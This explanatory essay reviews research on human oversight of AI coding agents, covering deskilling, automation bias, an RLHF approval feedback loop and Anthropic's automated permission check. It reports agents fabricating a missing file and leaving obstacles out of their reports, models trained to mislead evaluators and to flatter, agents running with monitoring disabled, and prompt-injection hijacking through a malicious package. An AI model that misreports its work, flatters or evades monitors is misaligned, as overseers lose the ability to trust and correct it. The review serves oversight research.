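*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists a further objection. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the two periods combined included only about 90 advanced adenomas, and a less watchful doctor would probably miss small, inconspicuous growths first.

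Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors who grow used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using AI. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may move their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

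A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

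| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination.

Both studies may be right, because the Norwegian doctors knew in the last phase that the AI was gone, while the Polish doctors kept alternating between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be a temporary effect that fades once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital could restore its doctors' vigilance fairly quickly, and the added burden under the fourth premise would be small.

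But the Norwegian result doesn't prove that skills are safe. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The uncertainty range for the experienced group also includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

According to *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), measuring lost skill would mean comparing how well people decide without help after a period of using AI with how well the same people would have decided had they never used it. That requires a comparison group that never had the AI, and neither colonoscopy study included one.

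### Skills that never form

AI may keep newcomers from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) gives the number of developers as 52. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Anthropic reports that the gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether a person can tell that code is wrong and why. The AI users finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

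This study is more relevant to oversight than most studies of learning because debugging is close to what the overseer of a coding agent has to do. It tests for lost skill immediately after people use AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* cautions that a drop in performance just after people lose access to AI may reflect lower motivation or the change in conditions, and there is little evidence on how long such effects last.

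Other experiments have had very different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary-school students. Compared with the control group, students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better on practice problems but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. When the tutor gave hints instead of solutions, the researchers detected no such deficit. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them did not keep their gains once they no longer had access to it.

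People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse once it was gone, but people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions a study by Karny and colleagues that detected neither a later loss of skill nor any lasting benefit. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population.

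Bainbridge's argument therefore has fair support for beginners who let AI produce the answers. For experts, it rests largely on one disputed study, whose result may reflect a change in attention rather than a loss of skill. A company that has senior developers do its reviews might see no problem for years, then find that their replacements never learned to debug.

### How tired approvals could train an AI

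Lost skill affects one reviewer at a time. Mitchell and colleagues describe a way in which poor oversight could change the AI itself, and so affect everyone who uses it:

1. An overseer who is tired or has lost track of an agent's work approves a plan quickly because its explanation reads well.
2. The company that makes the agent counts the approval as a success.
3. The company trains the agent towards outputs that people approve. This favours confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
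4. Such plans give the overseer less to examine and less reason to stop, so she approves the next ones even faster.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop and stress that no company has to intend it. It can arise whenever a company wants correct work that someone has examined but measures approval instead.

An example with invented figures shows when the loop would start. A company is choosing between two versions of an agent. The candid version mentions its doubts, and 95 per cent of its plans are sound. The smooth version leaves doubts out, and 90 per cent of its plans are sound. When the overseer examines a plan properly, she approves it only if it is sound. Otherwise, she judges it by how it reads, and approves 90 per cent of the candid plans and 95 per cent of the smooth ones.

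| Share of plans she examines | Candid version approved | Smooth version approved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 90% |
| Half | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| One in five | 91% | 94% |

Training on her approvals favours the better version if she examines more than half of the plans, and the worse one if she examines fewer.

The result depends on how she treats the plans she does not examine. If she approved all of them, the candid version would stay ahead, though by a smaller margin. Approving everything thus adds no useful information, but it does not push training in the wrong direction. The harm comes from reviewers who still reject some plans based on style. GPT-4's written rationales swayed the competition screeners on matters of judgement, which shows that such reviewers exist.

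### What training on human ratings has done

Each step of the loop is plausible, but researchers have tested some much better than others. Evidence from GitHub and from Anthropic's testers suggests that people approve agents' work more readily over time, though the reasons remain unclear. Researchers also have direct evidence that training on human ratings can make wrong answers more convincing.

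The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model convinced its evaluators more often without being right more often. Their rate of accepting wrong outputs rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

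Wen and colleagues tested whether training can exploit the limits of human judgement, not whether those limits get worse as a result. They did not use ratings from people whose scrutiny had declined over months, and the models in their experiment are now old.

Something closer to the loop happened in a real product in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it made the model excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, along with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This is good evidence that careless approval can affect a model through training. The loop broke within days because users noticed the flattery and complained. They would be less likely to notice if an agent started leaving awkward details out of its plans.

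Users' ratings are a poor guide here partly because people like to be agreed with. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In that research, AI models endorsed users' conduct more often than human judges of the same situations did, yet users preferred and trusted the more sycophantic models. This complicates the erosion argument, because it means trust can grow for reasons unrelated to how well a system does its task.

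Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs of "disempowerment", meaning exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users rated conversations with more potential for disempowerment higher than others. A company that trained on those ratings alone would reward such conversations.

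These users were mostly seeking help or advice for themselves. A developer who approves a database command has different motives and may learn within the hour that the approval was a mistake. Applying findings about chat ratings to agents' permission prompts is therefore an inference. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent could learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect and confine its problems to those, but this too is an inference. They cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failure, for example by fabricating a file they could not obtain, but no evidence that the agents learned to do so from inattentive overseers. They also present no case in which researchers observed the whole loop, from declining scrutiny to a changed model and back to declining scrutiny.

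### Using AI to judge AI

A reviewer who can no longer judge an AI's work alone may ask an AI for help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call the result a potential "dependency trap". People want AI for questions where human expertise is scarce or unreliable, but they need human judgement to be confident that the AI remains reliable on those questions. If they expect the AI to be competent, they may also show confirmation bias by favouring information that fits that belief when they read its answers.

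In the researchers' first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. For each one, they gave an answer, questioned an older OpenAI model about it, and could then change their minds. The researchers had told them the model was right most of the time. Its answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

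Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before they consulted the model and 71 per cent afterwards. The model alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. They resisted it somewhat more when it was wrong, and they reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where its original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, however, the model's replies during the conversation had supported the right answer.

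Half the participants first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In a second experiment, participants checked a model's answers with their own online research and became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

The first experiment is weak evidence of bias, because participants who had been told the model was usually right had good reason to lean towards it. The second is more troubling for oversight, because independent research is what a careful reviewer is expected to do. Neither experiment varied how much people trusted the model beforehand, so the idea that prior trust played a role remains an interpretation.

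Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people on their own. They found that participants had probably succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. People contributed knowledge that the model lacked. That contribution shrinks as models improve, and it would shrink faster if using AI also kept people from learning.

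### Adaptation, tools and fewer human ratings

People can adapt to AI agents, as they did to earlier tools, if they learn what they have missed. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after the researchers had shown them how their code really performed, but in ordinary work nobody shows them this. If companies also keep retraining agents on what reviewers approve, the faults that get through will increasingly be ones that reviewers have not learned to spot. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents are changing faster than research on how people cope with them.

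Better tools might help where practice doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an explanation only works if the reader has the attention and judgement to use it, and that it can increase misplaced trust. Recchia and colleagues' experiment supports the more specific conclusion that a tool can help people when the model is wrong by presenting the case against its answer. An automatic test doesn't need the reviewer's attention, but somebody has to know enough to test the right thing.

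A third reply is that better-aligned systems will need less checking because they more reliably do what people want. Lijo's model supports this only if a company has evidence that serious faults are rare, and unexamined approvals don't provide that evidence. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training on people's preferences can be part of oversight, provided that someone checks the approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing.

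The loop would also weaken if AI companies stopped relying on human ratings, and Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards using AI models to supply the feedback instead. They see this as a further loss of human correction, but they don't discuss that it also prevents a tired overseer's approval from distorting training. For code, a company can reward programs that pass automatic tests, whatever anyone thinks of the agent's summary. However, an AI judge trained on earlier human ratings may also favour confident prose, and a program that ignores refunds will still be rewarded if it passes the tests. Companies publish little about how much weight their users' approvals carry in training, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer's careless approval affects only her own project or also the next version of the agent.

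## Ways to keep review effective, and the case for automating it

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than twenty ways to support overseers, from enforced breaks to planted errors, but nobody has yet tried most of them on people who supervise AI agents. The evidence for the best-supported remedies comes from short experiments in which volunteers received advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong.

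### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who writes down her own answer first has something to compare the AI's answer with. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs. In the study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time gave advice. In one design, participants answered before seeing the advice and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation at once, or had no AI.

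| | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs (pooled) | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing people to think undid only part of the damage from wrong advice, and it did not make them more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. It rose by one, presumably because participants also rejected more good advice. A design like this is worth using where accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice, as when a radiologist can order a second scan but cannot undo a missed tumour. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer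 first over making them wait 30 seconds.

When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average the dislike was mild. They rated the forcing designs as more complex but were only slightly less keen to use them frequently (3.62 out of 5 compared with 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance. People who enjoy hard thinking gained the most from the forcing designs and were also the ones who clearly liked them less.

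A later experiment, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), isolated the effect of answering before seeing the AI's assessment. In it, 150 people judged the guilt of three defendants from witness statements that all pointed the same way. In the last case, a supposed AI system contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first.

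Most of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2 per cent of them then gave the right verdict, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group when they faced the same choice, and this difference could be due to chance. Of the 74 people who had judged first, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

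The first answer is therefore the useful part of this procedure, and an employer who wants the benefit should record it and send disagreements to someone else. In the tax example, the client's own answers exposed most of the adviser's mistakes because the firm looked up every disagreement. If the client had settled the disagreements herself after reading the adviser's answer, she might have hidden most of those mistakes. The procedure requires the reviewer to do the whole task, which is reasonable for a large loan but unworkable for 200 commands a day.

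Prompts that ask people to reflect take less time but have a poorer record. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Participants still found the what-if question more helpful.

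*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial, without AI, of a similar aid for doctors, an exercise meant to reduce errors in diagnosis. According to PSNet's summary (2019), the exercise did not improve accuracy, although the doctors believed it worked. An employer can't find out whether a prompt works by asking the people who use it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* mentions work in which such designs made automation bias worse.

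One likely reason for these failures is that people can answer many prompts without examining the case. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. If the AI's verdict is "insufficient evidence", a reviewer can copy it without looking at the trial. If the form instead asks which change to the trial would make the evidence sufficient, she has to notice who took part. A coding agent's prompt could ask the developer which of four folders a command will delete. Trattner supports his theory with simulations, so nobody yet knows how well such questions work over months of use.

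### Explanations that make a mistake easy to see

Written reasons made the competition screeners agree with GPT-4 more often on matters of judgement, but explanations may still help to reduce over-reliance in some cases. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

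In experiments with mazes, an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time told people which exit was correct. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, that route crossed a wall. The highlighting made no detectable difference in small and medium-sized mazes, but in the largest ones, which take a long time to solve by eye, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance in medium-sized mazes, because following them takes about as much work as solving the maze.

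The mazes were a favourable case, because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake. An AI that misunderstands a contract can give a wrong reading and a coherent argument for it, with no visible mistake like a path that crosses a wall. An AI should therefore attach evidence to its requests instead of argument. An agent requesting permission to delete a folder could list the files in it and when each was last opened, which the developer can take in faster than a paragraph on why the folder is obsolete.

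### Incentives, accountability and warnings

If people decide how much to check by weighing effort against reward, larger rewards should make them check more. In another experiment, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the payment for correct answers, and over-reliance fell. They tried to keep trust from influencing participants by withholding the AI's accuracy and giving no feedback during the main task. The result therefore supports the view that incentives can cause reviews to fail even when trust stays the same.

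Having to answer to someone can have a similar effect. In a follow-up to their simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that volunteers made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. It matters what people are held accountable for. Cigna's scorecards held doctors accountable for speed, which gave them a reason to look at less.

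Low stakes may also have inflated the automation bias seen in the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that many of the experiments that found the bias used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. In the survey's four studies that found no bias, experts did tasks close to their real work. Experts have followed wrong advice in other experiments, such as the one that gave Pakistani doctors written cases, but no patient's health depended on those answers.

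Warnings are cheaper than bonuses. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants how often an AI's medical advice was wrong, describing the same figure as either accuracy or risk of error. The AI influenced people less when they read about the risk of error. Experiencing failures seems to be more effective than being warned about them. Trattner cites research by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. It is unclear how long this effect lasts, since programmers who grew suspicious of an AI agent after a visible failure seemed to lose that suspicion once it got one task right.

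### Seeded errors

A developer whose agent rarely fails will see few failures unless someone plants them. The US Transportation Security Administration routinely projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays and records how often they notice. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the test organisers already know, and face sanctions if they fail. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a hidden back door in a program, and report the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss.

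They found no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its own agents' work each week, and staff read about 50 of them. The company acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate this human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

Besides measuring what a reviewer catches, seeded errors remind her that faults exist. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. The method has several difficulties:

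- Small tests say little. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent.
- People who suspect a test behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work.
- A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error, so the tester also has to count how many good outputs she rejects.
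- Someone must make sure that no planted fault does real damage. Anthropic solved this in its tester experiment by changing only the text of the prompt.

Lijo calculates that a reviewer should spend less time checking when the AI improves, so a falling catch rate isn't always a sign of carelessness.

### Monitoring, rotation and later defects

Recording how long reviews take is much easier than planting faults. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest recording whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Approving a long script in one second is strong evidence that nobody read it, but taking ten minutes is only weak evidence that somebody did, because the reviewer may have left the window open while doing something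 else.

She is more likely to do that if her pay depends on the clock. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data in performance reviews, and that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. Showing a reviewer her own figures, or reporting them only for a whole team, would reduce these risks but make it harder to identify a reviewer who approves everything without reading it.

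Companies can judge oversight by the defects that surface later, without watching anyone work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they randomly sample AI-generated work and record what kind of review each item had, which defects people eventually found, how serious they were and how long they took to surface. This measures what the employer cares about, and reviewers can't improve the result just by keeping work open on their screens for longer. But the method is slow and counts only the defects that somebody finds. An increase in defects could also mean that the agents had taken on harder work rather than that the reviewers had become worse.

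Rotation deals with fatigue by moving people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, which also gives them practice. But the incoming reviewer knows less about the project and has to spend time catching up. Alternating between work with and without AI may also not be enough to protect a skill. The Polish endoscopists did this, and their detection rate without AI still fell, though the reasons are disputed.

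### Fewer, larger decisions

The developer could spend ten minutes on each of ten plans in the 100 minutes she would need to read 200 prompts carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of permission prompts.

This suggests that people save their attention for the decisions that seem to need it. Someone who rejects two plans in five can't be approving them all by reflex. A plan also describes the agent's approach in ordinary language, so the user can check whether it matches what she wanted, while a single command often makes sense only as part of a longer sequence.

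The figures don't prove it, because plans and commands may differ in how often they deserve rejection. If 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of commands really needed changing, a reviewer who gave both her full attention would produce the same numbers. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to faults. Reading a plan may make the developer realise that she wants a different feature, and no work is lost if she changes it before the agent starts. To compare her attention directly, an experimenter would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and in prompts. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in plans, and participants judged those plans less accurately than the sound ones.

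A good plan doesn't guarantee good work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They recommend that the agent also present its changes together after finishing a logical unit of work. The developer can then compare the changes with the plan, but can't undo harm the agent has already done outside the project, such as by sending an email. Actions like that still need approval one at a time, and there should be few enough of them for the developer to read each request.

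### Getting the AI to report doubts and obstacles

A reviewer depends on what the agent tells her. If the agent cannot find a customer's file, fills the gap with an estimate and reports that the work is complete, she has no reason to look for the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests, the company's new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Instructions added to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

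It is encouraging that a few added instructions made such a difference, because a company can change instructions in a day, but retraining a model takes far longer. It also means that the same model may be more or less candid from one product to another. Training could make candour more dependable if companies rewarded accurate reports of failure, but rewards based on quick approvals would work against it, as in the example of the candid and the smooth agent.

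An AI's admission of doubt helps only if people act on it. Buçinca and colleagues told some participants how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. Any improvement over participants who saw only the AI's advice and an explanation was not statistically significant. People are likely to skip a warning that appears on every answer, so an agent should probably raise its doubts only at steps where they could change the developer's decision.

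### The case for an automated check

These remedies all try to make a person read more carefully, whereas Anthropic's auto mode automates routine decisions. As Anthropic described it at launch, the system lets an agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. For riskier actions, a second AI model makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about those it stops. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the quick pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job.

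The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to cause a bad decision. People who review an agent's work do read its explanations, and the competition screeners showed how persuasive such text can be.

An automated check doesn't get tired. In the tester experiment, it caught the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted, whereas people caught fewer as the prompts mounted up. It also acts before the command runs. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company can also test an automated check on thousands of planted commands overnight without monitoring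 its employees.

Lijo's formula can be used to estimate how much reviewing time an automated check could save. In his example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a fault, and checking is worthwhile for her above an error rate of 0.85 per cent. If 4 per cent of drafts are faulty, she should spend almost eight minutes on each, after which 0.85 per cent still go out with a fault. If an automated check first removes 83 per cent of the faults, only 0.68 per cent of drafts are still faulty, so she should not check at all, and slightly fewer faulty drafts go out than before. This assumes that the remaining faults are no worse and no harder to find than the ones the check removed.

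### Harm in ordinary use

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

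The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and Anthropic flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. This would happen whenever auto mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. They might be flagged more often because agents work longer without interruption in that mode, or less often because the check stops dangerous actions early.

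Users also chose the mode themselves. A developer may keep manual approval for work on a live database and use auto mode for a hobby project. Her manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if she reviewed every command well. The safety systems and the grader may miss the same kinds of harm as the automated check, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. A stronger test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and have people examine a sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

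The figures count against one defence of manual approval, because in the 6.3 per cent of sessions with serious harm, a person had the chance to stop the agent and the harm still occurred. Some of these users may have misunderstood the command they read, while others may have had a broad rule that let it run without a prompt.

### What the check misses

Estimates of how much the automated check misses vary with the test:

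| Dangerous actions | Share the check missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what its user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the check | 7% |

The first row is the most realistic but the least precise, since with 52 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic calls the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Willison pointed to the 11 per cent of commands that got through in the tester experiment.

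In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which did not give it permission to overwrite the project's history. The developer can judge this better than any check because she knows what she meant, so it would make sense to ask her when her consent is in doubt and leave other decisions to the check. This would work only if she read the question, and the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check would have allowed. But they were not working on their own projects and had given no instructions for a command to contradict.

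Attacks from outside are harder to assess. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 720 times to hijack agents through instructions hidden in the material they read, and no attempt succeeded in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09 per cent of attempts on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is weak evidence of how well the check works. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the package's tests. The command looks routine, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, a safeguard that works even if both the person and the check fail.

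### Trust in a second AI

The developer who turns on auto mode has to trust the check as well as the agent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues more generally that handing judgement to an AI does not remove the limits of review, because someone must then establish that the AI's judgement is correct. The erosion argument could also apply to the check. If it works well for a year, the people responsible for it may stop examining its decisions.

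Pistillo and colleagues add that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, and they report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Using several different checks reduces shared blind spots but doesn't eliminate them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An agent makes the same kind of error when it leaves an obstacle out of its report. Litvak did not count false alarms, which pooling many reviewers would presumably increase.

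Automated reviewers also need enough time and access. Lijo's AI reviewer caught a third of the planted errors when he allowed it to look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it looked up all nine lines. A company that saves money by limiting what its AI reviewer can look up may catch fewer errors without anyone noticing, much as an employer does by giving a caseworker two minutes per file.

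### A person who practises less

Automation also takes away practice. Trattner argues that people learn to judge claims mainly by checking claims themselves, and that an assistant known to make mistakes may therefore teach its users more than one that is always right. Having people answer before they see the AI's answer may not solve this. He cites experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who did so, and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation, learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right.

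A developer who approves commands within a second loses very little practice to auto mode, because she wasn't reading them anyway. A colleague who still reads every command loses more. Both will be out of practice when Claude Code returns to manual approval, which it does after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Some of these cases will be false alarms, but in others the agent has been trying repeatedly to do something dangerous, and the developer has to take over after hours without approving anything. Bainbridge's plant operators likewise had to take over from automation when they were out of practice.

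Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Employers who follow that advice have to decide in advance which changes are high-stakes, since an agent can't be relied on to recognise every one. They also have to give reviewers regular work on those systems, so that the reviewers can tell a dangerous change from a routine one. To test this, employers have to occasionally plant a fault among the changes under review.
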